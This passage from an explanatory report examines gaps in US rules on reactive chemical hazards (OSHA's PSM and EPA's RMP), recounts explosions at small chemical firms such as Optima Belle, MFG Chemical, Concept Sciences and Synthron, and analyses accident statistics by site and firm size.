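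The NFPA had designed the ratings for firefighters, and it told the board that they were not enough on their own to decide which chemicals to regulate. The ratings describe a single substance in storage and do not account for contact with anything except water. Only about 10% of the 167 incidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4, while nearly 60% involved one with a rating of 0 or no published rating.

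A 1999 accident at the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan shows the problem. A truck driver arrived at night with a load of sodium hydrosulfide solution. The shift supervisor had only received one kind of delivery on that shift, assumed this was the same kind, and sent the driver to a tank that contained ferrous sulfate. The two solutions reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which killed the driver. Neither chemical had an NFPA rating or was on OSHA's list.

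In 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, were blending aluminium powder (rated 1) and sodium hydrosulfite (rated 2) for another company when water got into the blender. The mixture heated up and ignited as they tried to empty it, and five of them died. The customer's safety data sheet rated the blend 3, but the NFPA had not rated it, so it wasn't on OSHA's list either.

Six labour unions responded to the Napp accident by asking OSHA to add chemicals rated 1 and 2. On the board's figures, a list of everything rated 1 to 4 would have taken in

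11% + 20% + 8% + 3% = 42%

of the incidents. This would have been a big improvement, but most of the incidents would still have been outside.

Regulators could not solve this by listing combinations. A set of n chemicals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and national and international regulations name more than 200,000 chemicals, so a complete list would need about

200,000 × 199,999/2 ≈ 20 billion

entries. It would still leave out temperature. Sodium and diglyme sat together in T2's reactor for batch after batch and became dangerous only above 390°F.

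A single plant has far fewer combinations to check. Twenty chemicals make 190 pairs, and the three ingredients of T2's first step make only three. Seven of the nine companies that answered the board's survey already used charts of this kind to look for dangerous combinations. Requiring each operator to study its own mixtures is therefore feasible, even though no agency could study every mixture in the country in advance.

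The advantage of a list is that an operator and an inspector can both quickly tell whether the rule applies. EPA put no substances on the RMP list for their reactivity because it could not find a property that reliably identified the dangerous ones. But a list has to be kept up to date. Fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate had a rating of 3, yet OSHA left it off its list. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up, citing "resource constraints and other priorities". In 2013 the chemical exploded at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, killing 15 people.

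### What could replace the list

The board considered several ways to extend PSM. The simplest was to define a class of highly reactive substances and mixtures, much as PSM already defined a class of flammable liquids. The test could be the heat a reaction releases, for example 100 calories per gram. That is enough to heat ice-cold water to boiling point, or to warm many organic liquids, which need less heat, by roughly 200°C. Such a test would cover mixtures that nobody has listed, but it could still miss an accident in which an unexpected chemical gets into the tank.

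Another option was to make companies evaluate their own processes, with PSM applying wherever the evaluation showed that a catastrophe was possible. This fits the hazard best because it can account for temperature, equipment and neighbours, but it depends on the evaluators' expertise. At T2 it would have legally required the study that the consultant recommended, although owners who had never worked with reactive processes might have done it badly.

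The board also considered requiring a "safety case", like the safety reports of upper-tier Seveso sites, which the regulator has to examine. A regulator with enough experts might catch what the operator has missed. The board thought that under any of these systems, regulators could exempt a plant that proved even its worst accident would not be catastrophic. This would reward companies for choosing safer designs.

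Under the evaluation option, regulators would first need a way to decide which companies had to do an evaluation. The board suggested criteria such as industry type, accident history or number of employees. A minimum number of employees would have protected T2's neighbours poorly, because it could have exempted the 12-person firm from the study it most needed.

In 1996 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute objected to a wider rule. They wrote to OSHA that the unions' proposed changes would greatly increase costs without substantial benefits, and that small businesses would bear much of the burden. They were probably right about who would pay, but a small firm faces a large bill mainly when it has not yet studied its reactions, which is also when it would learn the most from studying them.

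New Jersey was working on a rule for reactive mixtures at the time of the study. Its draft would have covered a process if the reaction released 100 calories per gram and the plant held enough material to produce a blast of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres, or at the site boundary if that was closer. The boundary makes a large difference. The mass of explosive needed to produce a given pressure grows with the cube of the distance, so a plant 50 metres from its boundary would reach the threshold with

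(50/100)³ = 1/8

of the material.

By 2022 New Jersey's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act programme covered both individual reactive chemicals and groups of chemicals that can become reactive when mixed, and it counted the total quantity on the site. The Chemical Safety Board recommended the programme to OSHA as a model. The board gave no accident figures for New Jersey, so the programme is better evidence that a state can write and run such a rule than that the rule prevents explosions.

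### OSHA's response

In 1997 a joint OSHA and EPA report on the Napp accident recommended that both agencies consider adding reactive chemicals to their lists. Neither changed its list, and in 2001 OSHA removed the subject from its regulatory agenda. Both agencies declined to send anyone to the board's May 2002 hearing on its study.

That September the board formally asked OSHA to extend PSM to dangerous combinations and process conditions, and to start recording reactive accidents. Congress had given agencies 180 days to answer the board's recommendations, but OSHA had not replied by 4 April, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline*. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reported that OSHA's head, John Henshaw, planned to rely on guidance to industry and on the general duty clause.

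On 2 February 2004, 24 days after T2 made its first full-size batch, the board voted unanimously to call OSHA's response unacceptable. Henshaw defended OSHA's voluntary and educational programmes in EHS Today's *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives "Unacceptable"* (2004). Occupational Health & Safety's *Chemically Challenged* (2004) reported that Carolyn Merritt, the board's chair, welcomed OSHA's efforts to raise awareness but wrote that the evidence still pointed to a need for a new standard.

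A wider PSM standard would have improved the chances of saving the people at T2, mainly by requiring a hazard study before the first batch. OSHA had taken about two years to take the original PSM standard from proposal to final rule, so it could have finished a revision before December 2007. Whether the revision covered T2 would have depended on the criteria OSHA chose. Even if it had covered T2, the company might not have read or followed it, since it had already failed to report MCMT under a law that clearly applied.

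OSHA took up the question again in December 2013, when it asked for public comments on possible changes to PSM, including coverage of reactive hazards. It has also collected data on reactive accidents since 2014. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* shows that the board accepted this data collection in October 2021 and closed its request for better records, 19 years after making it.

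In November 2022 the Chemical Safety Board described its request to amend PSM as its oldest open recommendation to OSHA. It listed 11 reactive accidents it had investigated, including T2, that together killed 28 people and injured more than 564. More than half of the deaths happened at West, where the danger came from a single well-known substance, so adding that substance to PSM's list would have dealt with a good part of the problem. In July 2023, after an explosion at Optima Belle, a West Virginia firm, the board sent OSHA three more recommendations. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary OSHA (Optima R13)* again listed the lack of PSM and RMP coverage for reactive hazards among the safety issues.

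### EPA's rule of 2024 and its proposal of 2026

EPA has changed the RMP more than OSHA has changed PSM, but mostly by giving new duties to plants that the RMP already covered. A March 2024 rule required some refineries and chemical plants to consider safer technologies and, in certain cases, adopt them. A plant that had a reportable accident would need an outside audit. The rule gave workers more say in safety decisions and gave some the authority to stop dangerous work. It also explicitly required companies to consider natural disasters, power cuts and the distance to their neighbours when they analysed hazards.

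In 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken much of this. Existing plants would no longer have to assess whether safer technologies were practicable or put them in place. EPA proposed either to abolish the requirement for outside audits or to keep it for ten years and only for plants with two reportable accidents in five years. The proposal would also remove the authority to stop work, the explicit wording on natural disasters and power cuts, and the requirement for backup power for equipment that monitors releases. EPA argued that the changes would remove duplication with PSM and relieve companies of burdensome requirements that no specific data had shown to reduce accidents.

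The Chemical Safety Board (2026) called the proposal "a significant step backwards" in comments dated 5 May. It pointed out that nobody could measure how well the new duties worked if EPA removed them before companies had fully carried them out. This is a fair answer to the complaint about missing data, though it does not show that the duties are worth their cost.

The board's best example was Honeywell's plant in Geismar, Louisiana. A release of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, killed a worker there in October 2021, and an explosion released more of it in January 2023. Another release seriously injured a contractor in June 2024. Honeywell had audited the plant itself in 2023. If the 2024 rule had already been in force, an outsider would have had to do that audit, possibly in time to prevent the third accident. Under EPA's weaker version, the outside audit would not have been due until 2026.

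When the board sent its comments, the 2024 rule was still in force and the changes were only proposed. Neither the rule nor the proposal would have covered T2. In the same letter, the board repeated its 2002 request that EPA extend the RMP to reactive hazards. EPA had said in 2022 that it intended to review its list with these hazards in mind, and almost four years later the board was still asking for an update.

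The board had five members when it made the original request, but the 2026 letter names only two, Chair Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson. If Congress accepts the White House's plan to abolish it, no independent federal agency will have the job of asking OSHA and EPA what became of the board's recommendations.

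## Have other small chemical firms had accidents like it?

At least four other small chemical firms have had similar accidents. An appendix to the Chemical Safety Board's report on T2 covers three of them: Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania (1999), MFG Chemical in Georgia (2004) and Synthron in North Carolina (2006). It also covers an accident at Morton International, the large company behind Morton Salt. A later explosion at Optima Belle in West Virginia (2020) is legally the closest to T2, because neither of the main federal rules covered the chemical. The rules did apply, or probably did, at the other three small firms, which suggests that wider coverage would not be enough to prevent such accidents.

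### Optima Belle and the hazards of contract work

Optima Belle was a toll manufacturer, a firm that makes or processes a chemical under contract for another company. The customer usually owns and sells the product, while the contractor supplies the equipment and workers. The workers handling a chemical may therefore not be the people who know it best. Safety then depends on what the customer tells the contractor and whether the contractor checks it. The 1995 explosion at Napp Technologies also happened during a toll job.

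According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023), Clearon, which makes disinfectants and swimming-pool chemicals, wanted a contractor in August 2020 to dry a white bleaching powder called sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate. The powder's crystals contain water, which heating removes. Clearon took the job to Richman Chemical, a broker, and Richman found Optima Belle, which had 29 people, including interns and contractors.

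Clearon had asked for a fluidised bed dryer, which blows hot air through the powder. Richman asked whether the job could be done instead in a rotary dryer, a closed metal vessel that tumbles the powder while steam heats it from outside. Clearon answered that it "could be viable". The board found no evidence that anyone fully evaluated the hazards of the switch, apart from checking that the metal would resist corrosion. The switch mattered because gas from decomposing powder builds up pressure in a closed vessel.

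Optima Belle did think about temperature. Clearon's safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards, gave a decomposition temperature of 240 to 250°C. The steam could heat the dryer to about 130°C at most, so the firm seemed to have a margin of

240 − 130 = 110°C

which would have satisfied even the 100°C rule of thumb that T2 broke. After the explosion, investigators had the powder tested in a closed container, and it began to run away at about 81°C. The dryer's maximum temperature was therefore about 49°C above the danger point.

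Clearon could have known this. Olin, an earlier owner of the business, ran similar tests in the 1970s and 1980s. Industry studies in the 1990s estimated that the powder could start to heat itself at between 45 and 65°C. This threshold is the lowest temperature at which a packaged quantity produces heat faster than it loses it, so it depends on the package size as well as the chemical.

Little of this reached the contractor, Optima Belle. In October Clearon sent a technology package and a report on decomposition, but the report covered the dried product, not the dihydrate powder that went into the dryer. Optima Belle read the report and replied that, with a few adjustments, it could apparently "stay in the safe range". The technology package required Optima Belle to develop its own process and Clearon to review it, so each company could easily assume that the other had dealt with the hazard.

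The explosion happened on 8 December 2020, during what the Chemical Safety Board's *Investigative Update* (2021) calls the first trial batch. The dryer held more than 8,000 pounds of powder, although nobody had tried the new method in a laboratory or a pilot plant. The runaway reaction had begun by the time the temperature reached 83°C. The dryer burst and killed a worker, John Mark Gillenwater II. Fragments hit a methanol pipe, which caught fire, and some debris landed almost half a mile away. The accident also released chlorine, and people within two miles had to stay indoors for more than four hours. Optima Belle estimated its property damage at $33.1 million.

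The board attributed the explosion mainly to Optima Belle's failure to understand, analyse and control the reaction. It listed Clearon's failure to pass on enough safety information as a contributing cause, along with both companies' weak safety management and the gap in the regulations. It also found that neither they nor the broker had effectively assessed the hazard. This division of blame seems fair, because Clearon had the best access to the old tests, but Optima Belle could have found published data or had a small sample tested before it filled the dryer.

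According to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board calls for changes to OSHA’s PSM standard*, one of the board's lessons for the industry is that a company that outsources a hazardous process still shares responsibility for its safety. The board asked Optima Belle and Richman to have all parties take part in hazard analysis and emergency planning for future toll jobs. It also asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which publishes industry guidance, to write new guidance that covers brokers.

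Primatech's *CSB Recommendations on Reactive Hazards to EPA and OSHA*, a note from a safety consultancy, adds that Optima Belle had no process safety management (PSM) programme. OSHA's PSM rules would have required one if the powder had been on the agency's list, so Optima Belle had the same kind of coverage gap as T2. But a hazard study that relied on Clearon's figure of 240°C could have reached the same wrong answer. The board's proposed change to PSM would also require companies to consult several sources about reactive hazards, including published literature and test data. That requirement might have mattered most at Optima Belle.

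### MFG Chemical broke rules that already applied

MFG Chemical employed about 35 people at two plants in Dalton, Georgia. Its accident also happened during the first production batch of a toll job, but this time both PSM and the RMP covered the process. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Vapor Cloud Release* (2006), MFG had implemented neither.

GP Chemical, the customer, was even smaller than its contractor, MFG. It had three full-time people in its New Jersey office and wanted MFG to make triallyl cyanurate, an ingredient for rubber and other polymers. One of the raw materials was allyl alcohol, a toxic and flammable liquid. Lyondell, a worldwide chemical producer and the only American manufacturer of allyl alcohol, supplied it.

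GP had made one test batch in a three-litre flask. It warned MFG that the reaction released a lot of heat and that operators would need to add the chemicals slowly. MFG then ran three batches in a 30-gallon reactor. In the first two, the operators added the solid ingredient a little at a time. In the third, they loaded everything at once but kept the mixture below 50°F, which was easy in such a small vessel.

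For the full-scale batch, MFG again loaded everything at once, this time into a 4,000-gallon reactor and with no temperature limit. The new reactor held about 133 times as much as the old one, so by the same geometry as at T2, it would have had about a fifth as much cooling surface per gallon. MFG expected to need the most cooling in a later step, when it would neutralise an acid. It did not realise that the main reaction could also produce a great deal of heat.

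On the evening of 12 April 2004, the reaction went out of control. The reactor released toxic vapour for nearly eight hours, and more than 200 families had to leave their homes. Nobody died, but 154 people needed decontamination and treatment, including 15 police and ambulance workers helping with the evacuation. Neither the firefighters nor MFG's staff had the protective equipment to go in safely and stop the release.

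A tanker had delivered 35,000 pounds of allyl alcohol a few hours earlier. PSM applied from 10,000 pounds and the RMP from 15,000, so both rules required MFG to analyse the process, review its safety and plan for emergencies before starting. The list and the thresholds covered this case as intended, but MFG did not follow the rules, and nobody enforced them in time.

MFG had qualified staff, including three chemists with doctorates and a chemical engineer who ran the safety programme, and it belonged to a trade association. The staff searched the literature for patents that might prevent the firm from selling the product, but did not look for the hazards of making it, although accounts of earlier accidents with the same chemical were readily available.

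MFG's business partners also missed chances to help. The only formal contract between GP and MFG was a confidentiality agreement, which let MFG keep improvements to the catalyst secret from GP. GP had the right to review the final recipe, but it did not arrange for anyone to attend the first batch. Lyondell visited three months before the delivery and asked for better fire equipment, protective clothing and training. It did not clearly tell MFG that the RMP applied, though its 74-page safety guide mentioned the rule in an appendix. In October 2009, five and a half years after the accident, MFG agreed to pay $270,000 in civil penalties, according to ISHN's *MFG Chemical agrees to pay civil penalty for toxic explosion* (2009).

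### Concept Sciences knew about the danger

T2's owners apparently did not know about the reaction that destroyed their plant, but Concept Sciences, which had about 20 full-time employees, had described its main hazard in its own safety data sheet. The firm wanted to be the first in the United States to sell concentrated hydroxylamine, which chip makers use to clean residue off circuits. Pure hydroxylamine explodes with about the same energy as an equal weight of TNT, and the data sheet warned of fire and explosion at concentrations above about 70%.

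The process was nevertheless designed to exceed that level. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *The Explosion at Concept Sciences* (2002), the company started with a 30% hydroxylamine solution and boiled it under vacuum. The vapour was mostly water at first, so the liquid left in the tank became more concentrated. The first stage was supposed to continue until that liquid contained 80 to 90% hydroxylamine. The firm collected its intended product, a 50% solution, in a separate tank.

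On 19 February 1999, the firm was making its first commercial batch at a new plant near Allentown. Shortly after 7 p.m., staff measured a concentration of 86%. They shut down the process at about 7:45, and the tank exploded at 8:14. The blast killed four of the firm's employees and a manager at the business next door, and injured 14 people. The board could not establish what triggered the explosion, but the possibilities included too much heat, friction in a pump, an impurity and the collapse of some of the glass equipment.

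Concept Sciences had done a hazard review, though the written result was only one page long. It recommended remote control, shielding and walls designed to direct a blast away from the workers, but the company installed none of them. A rule that only requires a hazard study might therefore not have saved this plant.

The firm's main customer, Ashland Chemical, had also raised a concern about the first site Concept Sciences considered, which was part of a strip of connected commercial buildings. Ashland planned to buy two million pounds of the solution and had provided $350,000 towards the equipment in return for a discount on later deliveries. It reviewed the site and concluded that it was "not a good location for a chemical process". The local zoning officer refused a permit there. Concept Sciences then moved into a similar building in another township, whose zoning did not prohibit chemical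 manufacturing. A daycare centre was within 900 feet, but the explosion happened on a Friday evening.

Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list, with a threshold of 2,500 pounds. The batch began with about 9,000 pounds of solution at 30%, which contains

9,000 × 0.30 = 2,700 pounds

of hydroxylamine, just above the threshold. OSHA cited the company for 20 alleged violations and proposed penalties of $641,200, as EHS Today's *Fatal Explosion Results in $641,200 Fine* (1999) reported. The two sides later settled for $250,000, and OSHA agreed to drop the word "willful", according to EHS Today's *Concept Sciences, OSHA Reach Settlement Agreement*. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against the company's president, but a federal court dismissed them because the regulation was ambiguous about whether it covered the process. A list is supposed to make coverage easy to check, yet in this case the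 chemical was on the list and the answer was still unclear.

More experience with the chemical might not have prevented the accident. Nissin Chemical of Japan was the world's only supplier of concentrated hydroxylamine until early 1999, and its process was similar. Its plant also exploded, on 10 June 2000, killing four people and injuring 58. The hydroxylamine was at a concentration of 85%.

### Synthron changed a recipe that normally worked

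Whether Synthron counts as a small firm depends on whether its owner is included. It had 17 employees in Morganton, North Carolina, and sales of about $3 million in 2004, but it belonged to Protex International, a French group with sales of more than $100 million a year. The Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) traces the accident to an order for 12% more of a paint additive than the plant normally made in one batch.

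The superintendent decided to make it all in one batch, which was less work than making two half-size ones. The plant produced the additive by linking small molecules called monomers into long chains, which releases heat. Operators normally added part of the monomer at the start and the rest gradually. This time they added almost all of the extra monomer at the start, so the reactor held 45% more monomer than usual when the reaction began. The managers also changed the mix of solvents because they were short of one of them. Together, these changes raised the mixture's boiling point by almost 5°C.

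A rough calculation shows why this was dangerous. If heat production is proportional to the amount of monomer and doubles with every 10°C, it would rise by a factor of about

1.45 × 2^(5/10) ≈ 2.05

According to the board's laboratory measurements, a 12% larger order had multiplied the heat the plant needed to remove by at least 2.3.

The condenser, which cooled the vapour and returned it to the reactor as liquid, could not do so fast enough. Deposits from 30 years of use had probably cut its capacity by at least a quarter. Workers had also secured the reactor's hatch with only four of the 18 clamps the manufacturer specified, so it began to leak at about 23 psi, well below the reactor's limit of 75. Flammable vapour filled the building and exploded on 31 January 2006, killing one worker and injuring 14 people. The company then filed for bankruptcy, and EPA took over cleaning up the site.

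Protex could have measured the heat of the reaction in its European laboratories, but it gave Synthron little safety support. Its president had recently replaced the plant's managers to try to increase sales. The new plant manager had been there nine months and the chemist three weeks, and neither had worked with polymers before. A parent company's money and laboratories therefore help a small plant only if someone arranges for the plant to use them.

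Synthron is the hardest of these firms to classify. A finished batch would have exceeded PSM's threshold of 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. State inspectors had last visited in 1996 and issued no citations under PSM. After the explosion they proposed many, which Synthron contested. The rule probably applied and Synthron did not follow it, so the case belongs with MFG as a failure of compliance and enforcement. However, the reactor held only 4,500 pounds when the reaction ran away. A firm that never made more than that could have had the same explosion while exempt from PSM.

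### Large companies have made the same mistakes

Morton's accident is a useful test of whether T2's size was to blame for its accident. On 8 April 1998, operators at Morton were making a yellow dye in a 2,000-gallon vessel. They probably overheated the mixture and turned on the cooling water too late. The intended reaction produced heat faster than the cooling could remove it, and the mixture became hot enough to decompose in a second reaction. The pressure blew the hatch off and the contents caught fire. T2's mixture went through essentially the same two stages nine years later.

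Morton had examined the process in a preliminary assessment in 1990 and a hazard analysis in 1995. Neither covered a runaway reaction, which the board describes as one of the most common reactive hazards. Like T2's, the vessel had neither enough cooling nor an adequate emergency vent.

Bayer CropScience, part of a much larger group than Morton, had a runaway reaction at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. Two operators died, and a 5,000-pound vessel flew as far as 50 feet. In ISHN's *CSB chairman cites process safety problems in August 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion*, the chairman of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) attributed the accident to a series of failures in managing process safety.

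These two accidents show that larger firms also overlook or mismanage runaway reactions, though small firms may do so more often.

### Patterns in the five small-firm accidents

| Firm | Staff | Harm | Stage of production | Main federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sciences, 1999 | about 20 | 5 killed, 14 injured | First commercial batch at a new plant | Chemical listed under PSM; OSHA alleged violations, but a court found coverage ambiguous |
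| MFG Chemical, 2004 | about 35 | 154 treated | First production batch | PSM and RMP both applied; MFG followed neither |
| Synthron, 2006 | 17 | 1 killed, 14 injured | Established product, altered recipe | PSM probably applied; Synthron did not comply |
| T2 Laboratories, 2007 | 12 | 4 killed, 32 injured | 175th batch | Neither applied, because the chemicals were unlisted |
| Optima Belle, 2020 | 29 | 1 killed, 3 others hurt or checked by medical staff | First trial batch | Neither applied, because the chemical was unlisted |

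The board investigated these accidents because of the harm they did. It does not write a report when a small firm's first batch goes smoothly, so the table can show how these accidents happened, but not how common such accidents are or how risky a first batch is.

In four of the five cases, the firm was doing something new at full scale. T2 is the exception, but its reactor had overheated in its first batches. The number of pounds on site does not indicate how much experience a firm has with a process. A check before the first full-scale batch, and again before any change to the recipe, would have come at the right time for all five firms. PSM already requires both checks, but only at plants it covers.

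Somebody also usually had the missing information or could easily have obtained it. Olin had tested Clearon's powder decades earlier, and a competitor of T2 knew how its mixture behaved. MFG could have read about earlier accidents, and Protex had the equipment to test Synthron's recipe. This is easier to see afterwards, when investigators know which fact to look for. Still, most of these firms needed access to existing knowledge more than original research. Concept Sciences already had the knowledge but needed someone to stop it from going ahead.

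The rules also failed to prevent these accidents for different reasons. A wider definition of reactive hazards could have brought T2 and Optima Belle under the rules. A longer list of covered chemicals would have changed little for MFG, Concept Sciences and Synthron, where citations and penalties came only after the accidents.

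## Are small firms more dangerous than large ones?

In American accident records, sites with few workers have fewer accidents per site than large ones, but more per worker. The best of these records come from plants that file under the RMP, so they are a poor guide to firms like T2, which had no listed substance and so never had to file.

### Who reports accidents to EPA

Under the RMP, plants send EPA five-year histories of accidents that killed or injured someone, did significant damage on the site, or did any known harm outside it, including forcing neighbours to evacuate or stay indoors. Kleindorfer and colleagues analysed two rounds of these filings. At least one accident was reported by 7.7% of the 15,145 sites in the 1999–2000 round and 6.4% of the 12,065 sites in the 2004–2005 round.

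Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues describe *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* (2004) as a retrospective cohort study. They looked back at accidents at the sites that had filed and checked which site characteristics were associated with more accidents. This method can show that accidents are more common at sites with larger stocks, for example, but it cannot prove that the stocks are the reason.

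Half of the sites in the first round had ten or fewer full-time workers. The average was 155 because a few sites were enormous, including military bases with more than 15,000 people. Most of the small sites were very different from T2, so they provide less evidence about firms like it than their number suggests. Farm suppliers, waterworks and sewage works made up about half of all filers, and they mainly held ammonia and chlorine. Of the small sites, 888 reported no staff, in some cases because they were storage sites that someone attended for only part of the year.

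EPA expected this when it designed the programme. According to its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency intended Program 2, a lighter set of duties, largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses. Program 2 does not require a safety review before start-up or a formal procedure for managing changes. Leaving these out may be reasonable for a chlorine tank at a waterworks, but it would have been a bad idea for any of the five small firms in the previous section.

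### Accidents rise with staff and with stocks

Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe compared the first round of accident histories with the size and hazardousness of the sites in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release* (2003). They counted workers and also gave each site a "total hazard measure". For each listed chemical, they divided the largest quantity on site by the threshold and took the logarithm to base 2, then added up the results:

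hazard = sum of log₂(largest quantity / threshold)

A waterworks with 20,000 pounds of chlorine holds eight times EPA's threshold of 2,500 pounds, so it scores log₂ 8 = 3. Doubling the chlorine would add only one point. A plant with ten listed chemicals, each at 32 times its threshold, scores 5 for each chemical, or 50 in total.

Both measures went with large differences in accidents:

| Type of site | Chance of at least one reported accident in about five years |
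|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 workers | under 3% |
| 1,000 workers | nearly 30% |
| Hazard measure below 5 | under 4% |
| Hazard measure of 50 to 150 | about 40% |
| Hazard measure of 300 to 400 | close to 100% |

The chance of an accident levelled off above 1,000 workers. It seemed to fall at sites with 5,000 or more, but the fall was not statistically significant.

By a rough calculation, the smallest sites made up only about a fifth of the 1,173 sites that reported accidents. If they were half of the 15,145 sites and each had a 3% chance of an accident, about 230 of them would have had one. Kleindorfer and colleagues concluded that small facilities "per se" were not the main source of accidents, contrary to what they called popular theorizing, and that the underlying hazard mattered in combination with size and location.

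That conclusion holds for the sites in the data, but neither comparison isolates the effect of having a small staff. Large sites usually hold more chemicals, which partly explains the rise with staff numbers. A better test for T2 would compare a 12-person plant with a 1,000-person plant that runs the same process.

The definition of an accident also exaggerates the difference. A chlorine cloud that drifts across an empty yard and does no harm is not reportable, but it probably would be if the yard were crowded. A site with more people could therefore report more accidents than another site with the same number of leaks.

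One result suggests that the regulators' lists identify dangerous sites reasonably well. Sites that also came under OSHA's PSM standard had a much higher risk of accidents, and their size and chemical stocks explained only about half of the excess. The rest probably arose because PSM applied to processes that were dangerous in ways the hazard measure did not capture, such as high temperatures or pressures, rather than because PSM itself caused accidents.

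### Per site or per worker

Whether large sites look worse than small ones also depends on what the accidents are divided by. Imagine an industry with 100 large sites and 1,000 small ones:

| | Large sites | Small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 100 | 1,000 |
| Workers per site | 1,000 | 10 |
| Accidents | 10 | 20 |
| Accidents per 100 sites | 10 | 2 |
| Accidents per 10,000 workers | 1 | 20 |

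Large sites are five times more dangerous per site, but small sites are twenty times more dangerous per worker. Both figures are correct, so a trade association for either group could cite the one that favors its members.

The real figures behave in the same way. A site with 1,000 workers was about ten times as likely to have an accident as a site with ten. But it had a hundred times as many workers, so per worker the small site was about ten times worse:

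(3% / 10) / (30% / 1,000) = 10

This somewhat overstates the gap per worker, because the percentages are for having at least one accident, and a large site is more likely to have several. The reversal happens whenever accidents increase with staff numbers but less than proportionally.

The rate per site is more useful to people who live next to a plant and to inspectors choosing which site to visit. For deciding how an industry should be organised, the rate per worker is more useful. If small and large sites in the invented example produce the same amount per worker, moving the work of one large site to 100 small ones would raise the expected number of accidents from 0.1 to 2. A customer who sends a hazardous job to a toll manufacturer makes the same kind of decision on a small scale.

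Neither rate gives a worker's own chance of being hurt, which also depends on how many people each accident injures. If an accident in the example injured 20 people at a large site and one at a small site, the risk would be the same for everyone:

(10 × 20) / 100,000 = (20 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.2%

### Small sites and small firms

The best evidence that small *firms* are more dangerous comes from the finances of parent companies. The researchers found complete public accounts for 306 parent companies, which owned 2,023 of the sites. They compared these companies' finances in one year with accidents in the next, adjusting for the number of workers and the hazard measure.

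Each extra billion dollars in the parent's annual sales went with a 1.9% lower risk of an accident at its sites (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.4%) and a 2.6% lower risk of injury (0.7% to 4.5%). If the effect compounds, a parent with $10 billion more in sales would have

1 − 0.981¹⁰ ≈ 17%

less risk of an accident at a comparable site. Debt went with more injuries. Each doubling of the ratio of debt to shareholders' equity raised the risk of injury by 12.2% (3.5% to 21.7%).

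Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute this to how much the owners stand to lose. A company with large sales loses more income when an accident interrupts production, so it has more reason to prevent one. In a heavily indebted company, lenders bear much of the loss from an accident but do not decide how much the company spends on prevention.

A small site may be relatively safe because it holds small amounts of chemicals, while a small firm may be relatively dangerous for the amount it holds. This would reconcile the two sets of results. But the financial evidence comes from companies very different from T2. All 306 published accounts, while most small private businesses under the RMP do not. EPA counted 2,257 small private firms that its 2026 proposal could affect. A trend among companies with public accounts may get steeper below a few million dollars of revenue, or it may disappear.

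### A few sites have many of the accidents

EPA's records for 2004–2013 cover 12,542 sites, of which 1,008 (8%) had a total of 1,517 reportable accidents. The 224 sites that had two or more accounted for 733 of these accidents (48%).

Luck would explain some repeat accidents, but not as many as occurred. The 12,542 sites had 1,517 accidents over the ten years, or about 0.12 per site. If every site had been equally likely to have an accident, about 85 would have had two or more, and practically none would have had five or more, according to the standard formula for rare random events (the Poisson distribution). The actual number with two or more was over two and a half times that, and 35 sites had five or more, including one with 19.

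Chemical manufacturers made up 12% of the sites and had 35% of the accidents. Over the decade, 17.6% of chemical manufacturing sites had at least one accident, compared with about 7% of the other sites. Repeat sites had an even larger share of the accidents among chemical manufacturers, where 99 of them had 70%.

The comparison by staff numbers mixes chemical plants with farm stores and waterworks, so a low accident rate among sites with ten workers mostly reflects the safety of ammonia and chlorine tanks. Small chemical manufacturers could still have a poor record.

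Regulators could inspect the 224 repeat sites much more easily than all 12,542, but this would not have helped at MFG Chemical, Concept Sciences or Optima Belle, where the accident happened on the first production or trial batch. A firm that goes bankrupt after its first explosion, as Synthron did, will also rarely become a repeat site.

The number of reportable accidents fell from 197 in 2004 to 123 in 2013. EPA cited a further decline between 2014 and 2023 to support its plan to relax the rule. The Environmental Protection Network, an advocacy group, replied in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the main duties of the 2024 rule had not yet taken effect in those years, and that 335 accidents in the period affected people or property outside the site. Neither EPA nor the group separated small sites from large ones in these arguments.

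### Deaths are too rare to compare

It is harder to say whether accidents at small firms are more severe. The first round of filings covered 1,896 accidents and 32 deaths, and the second covered 1,214 accidents and 48 deaths. With so few deaths, one disaster can change the result. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers, almost a third of the second total.

Injury counts have the same problem. In October 1995, poisonous vapour escaped from a railway tank car at a Gaylord Chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana. This one accident accounted for 4,624 of the 6,057 people in the first round who received medical treatment without being admitted to hospital, so a comparison of such treatments by site size would mostly reflect the size of the Gaylord plant.

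The quantity of material is probably a better guide to the worst that could happen than the number of staff. In the first round, the chance that a site reported an injured worker rose from about 3–4% at the lowest hazard scores to 50–60% at the highest. T2 shows that a tiny staff does not limit the damage much. Four people died there, an eighth as many as in all the accidents that more than 15,000 sites reported in the first round, which covered about five years.

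### Accidents that never enter the RMP data

The RMP data cannot be used to compare covered plants with uncovered ones, because the uncovered ones do not file. The data can therefore miss serious accidents. In February 1999, within the period of the first round of filings, an explosion at Concept Sciences killed a manager at the business next door, but the corrected figures for that round show no deaths among people other than employees and contractors. The explosion involved hydroxylamine, which was on OSHA's list but not on EPA's.

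Many more plants are missing than EPA originally expected. It estimated that over 66,000 sites would have to file. In 1999 Congress exempted flammable substances that a site used or sold as fuel, which removed about half of them. This would still have left

66,000/2 − 15,145 ≈ 18,000

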